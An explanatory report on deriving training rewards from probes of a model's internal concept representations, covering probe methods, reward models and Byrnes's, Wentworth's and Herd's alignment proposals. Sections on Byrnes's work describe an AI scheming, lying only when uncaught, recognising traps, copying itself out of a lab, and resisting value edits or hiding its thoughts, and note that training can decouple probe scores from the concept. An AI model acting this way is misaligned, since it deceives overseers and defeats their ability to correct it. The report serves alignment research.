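# Deriving Training Rewards from a Model's Own Internal Concept Representations

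## What does it mean to reward a model by reading its own concepts?

In machine learning, a reward is a number that scores one output of a model. A training algorithm uses many rewards to adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more common. The reward usually comes from outside the model, from a person's rating, a software test, or a second model's written verdict. Some researchers now fit a small detector to the model's internal state instead, use it to score each output for a concept such as truth or harmfulness, and train the model on that score.

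This approach is appealing partly because a detector takes very little compute to run. Checking whether a paragraph of biography is accurate takes a person with the right knowledge, or a model with a search engine, and training may need many thousands of such checks. The difficulty is that training changes the model that the detector reads.

### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. The model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, unlike its weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. The activations at one layer and one token form a vector, written h, which typically has thousands of entries in a modern language model.

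A single entry rarely means much by itself. The model's representation of a concept tends to be a pattern across many entries. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect the concept from the activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces probing to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks, and to Azaria and Mitchell, who in 2023 used probes to predict whether a statement given to a language model was true.

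*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives a typical recipe for a truth probe. The experimenter collects true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false ones, feeds each to the model, and saves the activations at the final token of a chosen layer. Seventy per cent of the statements serve for fitting and the rest for testing. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a weight vector w, with one weight for each entry of h, such that the score

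w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … 

comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. Many versions add a constant b. The logistic function σ turns the score into a probability, as in the probes that *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) fits at each layer of a model:

P(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 1.39 becomes 0.8. A simpler method skips the regression and sets w to the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. More elaborate probes learn how much weight to give each token, or replace the single vector with a small neural network. All of these are "readouts", a term for any function that turns activations into a score for a concept.

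Evidence that such scores track truth is mixed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that, after some preprocessing, sorted unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. But accuracy on test statements that resemble the training statements is weaker evidence than it looks. Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes failed on cases as simple as negated sentences. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites Marks and Tegmark's explanation that the probes may have picked up features that merely accompany truth in the training data. The same doubt applies to any reward built from a probe, even before training begins.

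### From a score to a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model under training is the policy, which one can think of as a rule for choosing outputs: π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and it depends on the model's weights θ. The trainer samples answers, scores them, and adjusts θ. Policy gradient methods choose the adjustment with a formula whose basic form is

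∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

Here J is the average reward, R is the reward for one answer, and E is an average over sampled answers. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make answer y more likely, and the reward sets how far to move them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a version that replaces R with the "advantage", which is the reward minus a baseline. For language models, the baseline is often the average reward over several answers to the same question.

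Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra." A truth probe reads the activations at the end of that sentence and returns 0.8, which is the reward. The trainer then samples three more answers. One names Canberra and scores 0.7, and the other two name Sydney and score 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the four advantages are +0.3, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. The update makes the Canberra answers more likely and the Sydney answers less likely, without anyone checking the answers against a reference.

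The reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, and the algorithm uses that number regardless of how it was produced, so a probe can replace a person without any other change to the training loop. The readings must also differ between answers. If the probe had returned 0.8 for all four, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, where they trained models to write practice tasks of suitable difficulty for other models. They found that a probe's accuracy on held-out examples was not enough to judge whether it would work as a reward, so before training they also measured how much the reward varied across the untrained policy's outputs. Their main reward is the probe's raw score rather than the probability, because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1 while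 the raw score preserves the differences.

### Other sources of the same number

A person could have scored the Canberra answer, but people are too slow to score every sample in a training run. The standard method, as Lambert describes it, is to collect human preferences between answers, train a reward model to predict them, and then optimise the policy against the reward model's scores. These scores measure what people prefer, which depends heavily on style.

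An automatic check would compare the answer with a stored key. This works well for mathematics and code, since a program can test the result, but it doesn't help with a long biographical answer that has no key.

The third alternative is a judge, a language model instructed to state whether the answer is correct. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge and a probe directly by using the same small model for both, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether an answer to a science question met a given criterion. The researchers extracted the model's judgement in three ways. They had it write a verdict, compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and fitted a linear probe to its activations. The written verdicts scored 0.443, the word probabilities 0.449 and the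 probe 0.835 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the "met" and "not met" classes equal weight.

The gap between the probe and the model's written judgements suggests that the activations hold information the model's words don't convey, but some of the gap comes from a difference in training. Both were scored against labels from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, and only the probe had trained on labels of that kind. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on GPT-4o's verdicts, its written judgements rose to 0.708, against 0.828 for a probe on the same fine-tuned model. Training therefore explains much of the original gap, but a sizeable one remains.

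The probe also worked as a reward. Training a policy on its scores raised the policy's science rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, with GPT-4o as the final grader. Training the same starting policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. A probe on the 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the small probe on fixed answers, at 0.864, but the policy it trained reached only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the same extreme score, which would leave little variation for the policy gradient to use.

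### Labels at the start, none for each case

The 0.8 for Canberra depends on judgements made earlier, when the probe was built. Most probes learn from labelled examples and then score new cases without labels.

How much a probe saves depends on how much money or computation each label takes. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 responses for their reward probe, for about $2.43 in total, and could then reuse the probe in later training runs of the same kind. Wolf and colleagues' labels take far more computation. To find out whether a practice task has the right difficulty, they have another model attempt it eight times, or three times for software tasks, where one attempt can take tens of minutes. They did this labelling in advance, fitting each probe on between 1,757 and 4,680 labelled tasks. During training, they replaced the attempts with one pass through a network and the probe. Labels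 can also come from a model with tools. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) presents reinforcement learning from feature rewards, a method that fits its probes to the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

Probes can work with few labels. The probe of Xie and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 0.767 with 50 training questions and 0.834 with 1,000. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used only one to ten examples of the target concept in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. With so few, adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples generally gave better probes than using a balanced set. They tested spam and dishonesty, and caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so the result may not carry over to subtler ones.

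A probe can also copy its labellers' mistakes. If the people or models who supplied the labels shared a false belief, a probe that fits their labels well may reproduce that belief in every case it scores.

### Three choices that separate the methods

A trainer must first choose which internal signal to use as the reward. Internal signals are computed from the model's own activations, probabilities or predictions, with no external label for the case at hand. The Canberra example uses a concept, truth. A trainer could instead use the policy's confidence, such as the probability it assigned to the word "Canberra", or its consistency, such as whether the same model, asked separately, rejects the claim that Sydney is the capital. Prediction error, which comes from a different tradition, is the gap between the prediction of a world model (the part of a system that predicts how the world will be)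 and what then happens. Rewarding this gap pushes a system to explore. Confidence, consistency and prediction error can be computed without labels even at the start, but they don't necessarily track truth, since a model can confidently and consistently claim that Sydney is the capital.

A live readout uses the activations of the network being trained. A frozen readout uses those of a network whose weights do not change during training, usually a copy of the policy saved at the start. For example, if the policy writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the frozen copy processes that text and the probe scores the copy's activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) adds a third option, which is to read a separate model. Xie and colleagues did this when they used a 1.7-billion-parameter grader to score a 4-billion-parameter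 policy, so the concept that earned the reward was, strictly speaking, the grader's rather than the policy's.

Wolf and colleagues point out that if the reader is a frozen copy, the policy cannot gain reward by shifting the activations that the probe reads, because only the policy's text reaches the copy. Freezing also fixes the copy's knowledge at the start of training, so facts that the policy learns later do not improve the reading.

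*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses "frozen probes" to mean probes whose own weights stay fixed, even though the activations they read come from the changing policy. In this report's terms, that is a live readout.

The last choice is whether the gradient passes through the readout. In the policy gradient formula, the score is a plain number, and training changes only which answers the policy tends to give. With a live readout, the trainer can also use backpropagation, which computes how each weight affects a result, to adjust the weights so that the score itself changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does this to push activations to the harmless or honest side of a probe's boundary. A sentence's score can then change even if its wording doesn't. For example, the activations for "The capital of Australia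 is Sydney" could drift until the probe returns 0.8.

Blocking that gradient removes only its direct effect. As Fel and colleagues stress, the reader still changes, because each update alters the policy's weights and therefore its activations.

| Activations read | Gradient through the readout? | What can raise the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Yes | Different text, or different activations for the same text | *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* |
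| Live | No | Different text; activations can still shift as the weights change | The "detached" case in Fel and colleagues |
| Frozen copy of the policy | No | Different text only | Wolf and colleagues |
| Separate frozen model | No | Different text only | Xie and colleagues |

The central worry for every row is that training reinforces any change that raises the score, whether it makes the answers truer or only shifts the wording or activations to where the readout scores high. In the second case, called decoupling, the score no longer measures the concept, but the reward rises just as it would if training had worked.

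## Who proposed it, and how is it supposed to work?

Experiments with probe rewards usually score an answer after a language model has written it. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, has made a more ambitious proposal to read what a system is thinking about and reward it when its thoughts and plans involve something good, such as human flourishing.

Byrnes's proposals are for what he calls "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns with algorithms similar to those of the human brain. AGI here means AI that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects. He expects such a system to use model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner builds a world model and plans with it. Nobody has built one, so his proposals rest on argument and on comparisons with human psychology.

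In this kind of system, the world model produces thoughts, which include plans, memories and ideas about distant places. A learned value function gives each thought a number, and the system acts on plans with high values and drops those with low ones. The reward function is separate code that trains the value function. In a simple textbook version, the learning rule after each step is

V ← V + α · (reward + V′ − V),

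where V is the value of the current thought, V′ is the value of the next one, and α is a small number that sets how fast the system learns. A child who loves sweets gives a high value to the thought of eating a whole bag. If the child eats the bag and feels sick, the brain's reward function returns a negative number, and the value of that thought falls.

The value function determines which plan the system chooses, and the reward corrects the value function only afterwards. That correction can come too late. For example, if the value function favours copying the system out of the laboratory, a negative reward after the system has escaped can't prevent the escape.

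### The thought assessor

In a series of posts on brain-like AGI, Byrnes describes a "thought assessor", a learned function that scores the current thought on one quality. To build an assessor for human flourishing, people label the moments in a large amount of video when it should be active. The system watches the video, and supervised learning (training on labelled examples) adjusts the assessor until its output matches the labels. The programmers then base the reward function on that assessor alone. The system receives reward for thoughts that amount to "this plan will lead to human flourishing", and the value function learns to favour such plans.

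Byrnes is fairly optimistic that this would work technically, meaning that the system would act to bring about whatever matches its concept. He is much less sure that people would like the result.

A thought assessor is a live readout because it reads the world model of the system being trained. Once the system is deployed, it gets no more labelled videos, and Byrnes would freeze the assessor's weights. But the world model keeps learning, so he suspects the system might need more labelled video occasionally to keep the assessor up to date.

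His fuller design has many assessors. Some are for safety, such as "this plan involves me being helpful" or "this plan does not involve deceiving anyone". Others are for the task, such as designing a better solar panel. He also suggests adding 30,000 more, one for every word in the dictionary, solely to help programmers see what the system was thinking about. These would not affect the reward.

Byrnes warns against adding the scores, because a very high score from one assessor could make up for very low scores from the others. He prefers a function with strongly diminishing returns, or minimum thresholds. Suppose one plan scores 1 for honesty and 1,000 for usefulness, and another scores 100 for each. Adding the scores favours the first plan by 1,001 to 200, but adding their base-10 logarithms favours the second by 4 to 3.

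Video used to label honesty can show Alice deceiving Bob, but the programmers want the system not to deceive people itself. A system that dislikes all deception might try to take control of people to stop them from deceiving each other. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem and doesn't know how to solve it. The fallback is to let the system act and then label what it does, but this is dangerous and gives people no good way to distinguish "it said something dishonest" from "we caught it saying something dishonest".

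### Why read thoughts at all?

Byrnes thinks almost all ordinary rewards have the same problem with getting caught. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025), he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's visible actions or the state of the world. The name comes from the school of psychology that studied outward behaviour and set thoughts aside. Examples include game scores, software tests, and the scores of a reward model that reads only a language model's text.

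A probe reward is also behaviorist if the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, because that copy receives only the policy's text. The reward is non-behaviorist only if the probe reads the policy's own activations during training.

He argues that a penalty for lying is, in practice, a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose a system has 100 opportunities to lie, and its overseers would catch the lie in 95 of them. Each lie gains 1 point, and each lie that is caught also loses 10. A system that never lies scores 0, one that always lies scores −850, and one that lies only on the five occasions when nobody would notice scores +5. Raising the penalty to 1,000 makes the score for constant lying far worse but doesn't change the score for lying only on those five occasions. If the system can learn to recognise them, training favours lying only then.

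Byrnes expects this to end in scheming, in which a system pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do something terrible. His standard example is an AI that would secretly copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power there. Such a copy could help with almost any goal the AI had learned in training.

One possible remedy is to set traps by giving the system fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes replies that the system would learn to recognise the traps. A prisoner caught escaping several times still wants to be free, and would leave if a riot left the gate open. He answers the suggestion that "follow the rules" is a simpler lesson than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" by pointing out that existing systems already learn rules with exceptions. MuZero, a game-playing program, can learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except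 when they turn blue.

He admits that the argument is not conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward. He also accepted in 2025 that training on human preferences had not produced language models that plot coups. He thought this was because most of their ability came from predicting text, and comparatively little from reinforcement learning. He expects the argument to apply to language models if reinforcement learning comes to provide a larger share of their ability.

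Reading a system's thoughts helps only if it reveals something that observing behaviour would miss. A commenter on the post asked whether the same argument defeats any imperfect method of reading thoughts, because a system could learn to have thoughts that the method fails to flag. Byrnes agreed that it defeats at least some non-behaviorist rewards. For instance, he thinks curiosity rewards, which depend on a system's internal predictions, make alignment harder. He does not work out which rewards escape the argument, and he calls this the post's main unsatisfying aspect. In 2026 he defended training with interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts represent.

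### Caring about what is out of sight

Human compassion is Byrnes's main evidence that a reward can depend on thoughts and still produce decent behaviour. A person who believes that a distant friend is suffering feels bad, even though nothing they can see has changed. In *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he tries to explain how a brain could produce this reaction, starting with a simpler case.

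Seeing a large spider is unpleasant, and evolution could build a detector for that sight because spiders have a recognisable shape. A hidden spider is also a threat, but it has no visible shape to detect. If the brain sent a negative reward only when the detector fired, a person who saw a spider and then shut their eyes would feel better at once. The idea of a hidden spider might seem bad at first because it resembles the sight of one, but no negative reward would follow it, so the value function would eventually learn to treat hidden spiders as harmless.

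Byrnes's solution is to put a second learner, a trained predictor, before the reward. The predictor learns which thoughts usually accompany the sight of a spider. It then responds to those thoughts even when no spider is visible, and its response triggers a real negative reward, so the value function keeps treating the hidden spider as bad. Byrnes calls this generalisation upstream of the reward signal. In downstream generalisation, the value function applies what it has learned to similar cases but unlearns this when the reward fails to confirm it.

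He thinks that compassion works much the same way. The brainstem has built-in detectors for human faces, voices and touch. While these detectors are active, a trained model learns which patterns in the brain go with the presence of another person. When nobody is there, the model stops learning but still responds to thoughts about people. So a person who betrays an absent friend without being caught will still be hurt by the thought of the friend's pain. If the model kept learning while the friend was absent, it might learn to stop responding to that thought.

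Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers him bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for destroying a planet of happy aliens, so far away that nobody could ever learn of it. He would refuse because thinking about the aliens would trigger a negative reward in his brain. An AI with a behaviorist reward would have no such reaction.

Byrnes later decided that he had overstated the importance of the pause in learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), he writes that pausing some kinds of learning does not by itself produce kindness, and tends to lead to things like phobias and aversion to risk. The key feature of the alien example is that the reward depends on a belief about whether the aliens are happy, so a designer has to find that belief inside the system and connect the reward to it. Byrnes's account of the brain is itself a hypothesis, so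 although human compassion shows that some mechanism of this general kind may be possible, it does not establish that this one would work in a machine.

### Editing the values directly

In 2023 Byrnes proposed a plan for what he calls "mediocre alignment". The programmers train the system for capability until it has learned the concept of human flourishing, which it needs to understand human language. They find the activations that go with the concept, perhaps by recording what is active when a character in a video says "human flourishing". Then they edit the value function so that those activations have an extremely high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero. They do not use the concept to compute a reward.

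He compares the result to a teenager who hears the person they most admire say that the moon is wonderful. The teenager starts to gaze at the moon, collects moon-themed cards, and would be appalled by a villain's plan to blow it up. Nobody had to reward each reaction separately, because a high value on one concept spreads to any thought that contains it.

In Byrnes's simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

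V(thought) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Each v is the value of one concept, and each a is the weight of that concept in the thought. Suppose that "human flourishing" has a value of 10 and every other concept has a value of 0. The thought "I will recharge my battery" has a value of 0. The thought "I will recharge my battery so that I can go on helping people flourish" has a value of 2 if flourishing has a weight of 0.2.

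A real system could not work out every small chore by reasoning from flourishing, so Byrnes would let it learn new values for useful steps while its old values faded. Another risk is that the system might then come to care about those steps for their own sake. He hopes the steps would end up with lower values than flourishing, since they get their value from it.

The edit happens once, whereas a reward keeps changing the value function throughout training. Under the thought-assessor scheme, the learning rule raises the value of any thought that activates the assessor, even one that does so through a flaw in the assessor. A one-time edit removes that continuing pressure, but pressure from planning remains because the system still compares plans by how strongly they activate the concept, and a strange plan could activate it more than a good one.

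A system might also fool itself into believing that people are flourishing. Byrnes replies that the system would judge any plan to deceive itself by its current values and rate it poorly, just as someone who loves the moon would not be satisfied with a paper circle on the ceiling. A commenter objected that people often do settle for the paper circle. Someone who wants others to be happy but can't tell a real smile from a forced one cares, in practice, about the shape of people's mouths. Byrnes's reply therefore depends on the system already having a good enough concept.

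### Wentworth and Herd

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed a similar edit for a different kind of system in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that an advanced AI would contain a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. With good enough interpretability tools, people could find both the search process and the system's concept of the intended goal, then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

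Wentworth's plan requires much more from interpretability than a probe reward does. A probe only has to return a useful score, but this plan requires people to find both the concept and the machinery that pursues goals, then write the concept into that machinery correctly. The system may not have a ready-made concept for the target, in which case they would have to build it from concepts the system does have. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

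He also relies on what he calls natural abstractions, concepts that many different minds would learn because the world makes them useful. "Daytime" is one of his examples. Light levels at many places in the same area rise and fall together, so a single concept summarises all of them. If human values or intentions are not natural in this sense, the system may have no suitable concept to aim at. *The pointer resolution problem* raises a milder worry, that the concepts might exist but be very fuzzy.

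Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted the assumption about search. He argued that an efficient system would rely on shortcuts suited to its task, so changing its goal could leave it with the wrong shortcuts. Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance between two points helps with any route. Shah came to accept that a system could be built the way Wentworth described, though he still expected real ones to be more specialised.

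Shah also objects that retargeting a search with crude tools would be useless or worse, whereas even a crude reading of an opponent's activations could help expose a dangerous plan in a debate between two AI systems. Wentworth himself would not want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He values the proposal mainly as a baseline, because it removes the problem of a system learning a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded but still leaves the problem of choosing the right goal.

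Seth Herd described this family of ideas in general terms in *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024). Most alignment work on neural networks tries to create good goals by choosing what to reward. Herd would instead let a system learn its representations by any method and then select some of them as its goals. He thinks rewarding behaviour may work, but he shares the concern that behaviour is an imprecise guide to values and that what the system learns from those rewards may not carry over to new situations.

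How much interpretability this needs depends on the system and the goal. If the goal is a pattern of activations, someone has to find the pattern. If the system is an agent built around a language model, people can state the goal in words, though the agent will act on its own understanding of them, which may be wrong. Herd suggests that a simpler goal would reduce the need for precise interpretability. He has come to favour systems whose central goal is to follow instructions, so that a person can correct a poorly chosen aim.

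### Finding the right concept, and keeping it

Playing a video in which someone says "human flourishing" may not be enough to find the activations for that concept. The activations found this way might instead represent "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'", or even "a person saying them in a video". Byrnes accepts that this could make the plan fail. Before making any edit, he would look for other situations in which the activations occur and study what the activations connect to. The system must also understand that the real world is real and that videos are not, which might require some training in a robot body.

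This difficulty is partly why he chose human flourishing as his example. An AI can learn that concept by watching people. To find the AI's concept of "I am being sincerely helpful", people would have to identify times when it was sincerely helpful, and they could not tell from its behavior alone whether it was sincere or pretending.

A concept that is correct today may also stop being reliable later. "Human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations that usually occur together in the world as it is, but new technology could separate them. Byrnes imagines an AI that stops human society from changing, because change would weaken the match with its concept. It might even replace people with an endless computer simulation of happy characters, if nothing it could do with real people matched the concept as well. If the assessor's weights were frozen while the world model kept learning, the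 assessor could also end up responding to something unrelated.

Byrnes thinks a monitor could probably detect when this was starting to happen. Assessors that usually agree might begin to disagree, or the system's assessment of a single plan might keep changing as its attention moved from one aspect to another. Deciding what to do next is harder, and in the 2023 plan his answer is to hope for the best. The system could reject every doubtful plan, but if that left it unable to do anything useful, its owners would be tempted to make it less cautious. It could shut down and show its activations to the programmers, who might not be able to interpret them. Or it could ask people for guidance, but "asking for guidance" is another concept that could fail in an unfamiliar case, for example if its supervisor were drunk or confused.

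Timing is also a problem, because the system has to understand human flourishing before anyone can edit its values, but by then it might be clever enough to resist the edit or hide its thoughts. Byrnes hopes that this understanding would come long before the ability and the will to resist, giving the programmers time to make the edit. Keeping the system isolated would help, and it might learn its first concepts by passive observation. He doesn't think the problem is unsolvable, but he has no test for when the system understands enough to be edited or when it has become able and willing to resist.

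### Human social drives as a model

By 2026 Byrnes had moved from a single concept towards a set of rewards based on human social life. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* focuses on two of them. Sympathy Reward is pleasure at believing a friend is happy and displeasure at believing they are suffering. Approval Reward is pleasure at believing an admired person thinks well of oneself. Because both depend on beliefs about other people's feelings, an AI with these drives would need readable concepts of human emotions.

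He considers several ways to give the AI these concepts. The AI could have human-like emotions itself and learn the concepts from its own case. Programmers could build the concepts by hand, though he doubts this makes sense, because the hard part is how emotions relate to everything else in the world. Or the AI could watch a lot of video and form its own concepts, which the programmers would then locate and label. He leans towards this last option, which again makes the reward depend on interpretability. He would also use ordinary face and speech detectors to make sure the AI was paying attention to a person when the social rewards took effect.

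Sympathy Reward alone could be disastrous, because an AI that cared only about pleasure might strap everyone to a table and supply them with heroin. Byrnes looks to Approval Reward to counter this, since it leads people to take pride in being honest and respecting what others want. But a powerful AI that sought approval could brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes argues both sides and concludes that a sense of virtue could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right setup.

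Byrnes currently prefers the option of an AI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would dislike feeling confused, enjoy working things out, and come to take pride in telling people what it had found, even when they didn't want to hear it. Its task would be to think through the dangers of advanced AI and discuss the options with people. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives seem worse.

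Designers of all these schemes must also decide whether to keep updating the learned readings of good and bad. If they keep updating them with new labels, the AI will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, in which the labels no longer match what the designers intended. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will change until the old readings no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable but leans towards continued updating, partly because human values already develop that way.

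## Is an ordinary reward model already a concept readout?

The reward models in standard preference training also compute their scores from a network's activations. They are similar enough to probes that their track record is relevant to the proposals of Byrnes and others. That record is also much longer than that of probe rewards.

### Building a reward model

The last layer of a language model turns the final activations into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token is likely to come next. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a "reward head", which turns the same activations into a single number. In the simplest version,

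r(x, y) = w·h + b,

where h holds the activations at the end of answer y to question x. This is also the formula for a linear probe.

Nobody labels an answer with the score it should get. Instead, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a rater picks the first answer:

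P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of this loss over all the pairs:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer the rater picked and y⁻ is the other one.

Suppose one answer explains why Australia chose Canberra as its capital, another only names the city, and a rater prefers the explanation. Early in training, the reward model gives the explanation 0.5 and the short answer 1.5. The difference is −1, so the model assigns the rater's choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the explanation's score and lowers the short answer's. Once the two scores swap, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. When the explanation leads by 3 points, the loss is only 0.05, and the pair has little further effect on training. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, because the loss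 depends only on the difference.

Fitting a probe changes only w and b and keeps the network's weights fixed. Training a reward model usually also changes the layers below the head, so h changes along with w.

A reward model also has a different target, which *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes as an overall notion of "goodness" that preference data reveal. Raters may pick one answer because it is accurate and another because it is polite, and the loss treats both choices alike. A reward model that gives a high score to "The capital of Australia is Sydney" may have predicted its raters' preferences correctly, whereas the same score from a truth probe would be an error.

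Even on reasoning problems, which have right answers, the score is a poor measure of correctness. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested leading reward models on several sets of these problems and found that their scores depended heavily on learned patterns and on whether the reasoning steps were complete. It concludes that the models evaluate logical structure and do not verify that the reasoning is correct.

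### What the pretrained network contributes

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) kept the weights of a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, fixed and trained only a small nonlinear head on 400,000 preference pairs. This reward model picked the preferred answer in 63.8% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training the layers below the head as well raised this to 72.1%. The existing representations were therefore enough for about 60% of the fully trained model's improvement over guessing.

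With only 40,000 pairs, the frozen version still scored 63.9%, while the retrained one fell to 68.8%. More labels did not improve the frozen version, which suggests that its score was limited by what its head could extract from the fixed activations.

Xie and colleagues' probe did well on a frozen network of similar size, but it only classified whether an answer met a stated criterion. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) also reports strong results from reward classifiers fitted to the internal representations of general models such as Llama and Mistral. A specific quality may be easier to read from a frozen network than a rater's overall preference. These studies used different tasks and measures, though, so the comparison is loose.

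Retraining has a cost. The reward head starts with random weights, and adapting the layers below to it can distort representations that the network learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues kept the original output layer beside the reward head and trained both, with the loss

L_total = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text.

L_text is low when the network can still generate suitable text, and α sets its weight. In the most stable version, the text is the answer that raters preferred. This version raised accuracy only from 72.1% to 73.2% on familiar data, but from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness whose questions differ from the training data. Preserving the pretrained representations seems to help most with unfamiliar cases. But some of the gain may come from L_text training the network on the same preference labels in a second way.

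### A reward in the model's own probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that a language model contains a usable reward before anyone trains it on preferences. Their argument relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which observes an expert's behaviour and infers what reward the expert is maximising. A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text, and one can treat the writers of that text as the experts. Li and colleagues prove that the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, then solve one version of the inverse problem. The reward for a whole answer comes out as

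r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x),

where α is a constant and V(x) depends only on the question. When two answers respond to the same question, V(x) cancels, and the better answer is the one that the model considers more probable. For example, if α is 1 and the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.005, the rewards differ by log 4, or about 1.39. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a preference of 0.8 for the first answer.

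Li and colleagues tested this reward on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs for evaluating reward models. The reward averaged 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preferences. But the probabilities came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model already tuned to follow instructions, so the test does not show what pretraining alone provides. Scores also varied widely by subject, from 91.2% on safety to 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. On the hardest pairs, the reward scored 49.4%, no better than chance.

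The reward also depends on the prompt. On pairs that tested academic preferences, it was 76.9% accurate when the prompt described those preferences and 30.4% accurate when the prompt described preferences about entertainment. A trainer could therefore target a particular quality by describing it in the prompt.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on rewards from a fixed copy of itself. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In the one example they present in detail, the model failed to solve the problem and drifted into nonsense before this training, but gave a short, clear solution afterward. Part of the gain may therefore come from less rambling. Their theory implies that repeating the process with the improved model's own reward would bring no further gain, since the model is already optimal for that reward.

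The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. This is a strong assumption, because internet text includes much that nobody would want a model to imitate. If many writers repeat a false belief, the model may give it a high probability and therefore a high reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could amplify its own biases this way and suggest occasional correction from people or fixed rules.

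The formula also gives the highest reward at each step to the most probable token, even if the resulting text is dull. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this a "triviality bias" and proposes a correction for open-ended writing.

### Values inherited from the base model

If a reward model's scores depend partly on pretraining, two reward models trained on the same preference data from different starting networks should score answers differently. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that they do. They ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, the same developer had trained two reward models on the same preferences, one built from Gemma and one from Llama. The Gemma model gave its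 highest scores to variations of "Love", while the Llama model scored "Freedom" highest.

The 2026 study covered ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. It used word lists from psychology for "agency" (individual achievement) and "communion" (relationships). Models built from Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built from Gemma did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever, so the models weren't just favoring certain words regardless of the question. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the next-word probabilities of the pretrained networks, before any preference training.

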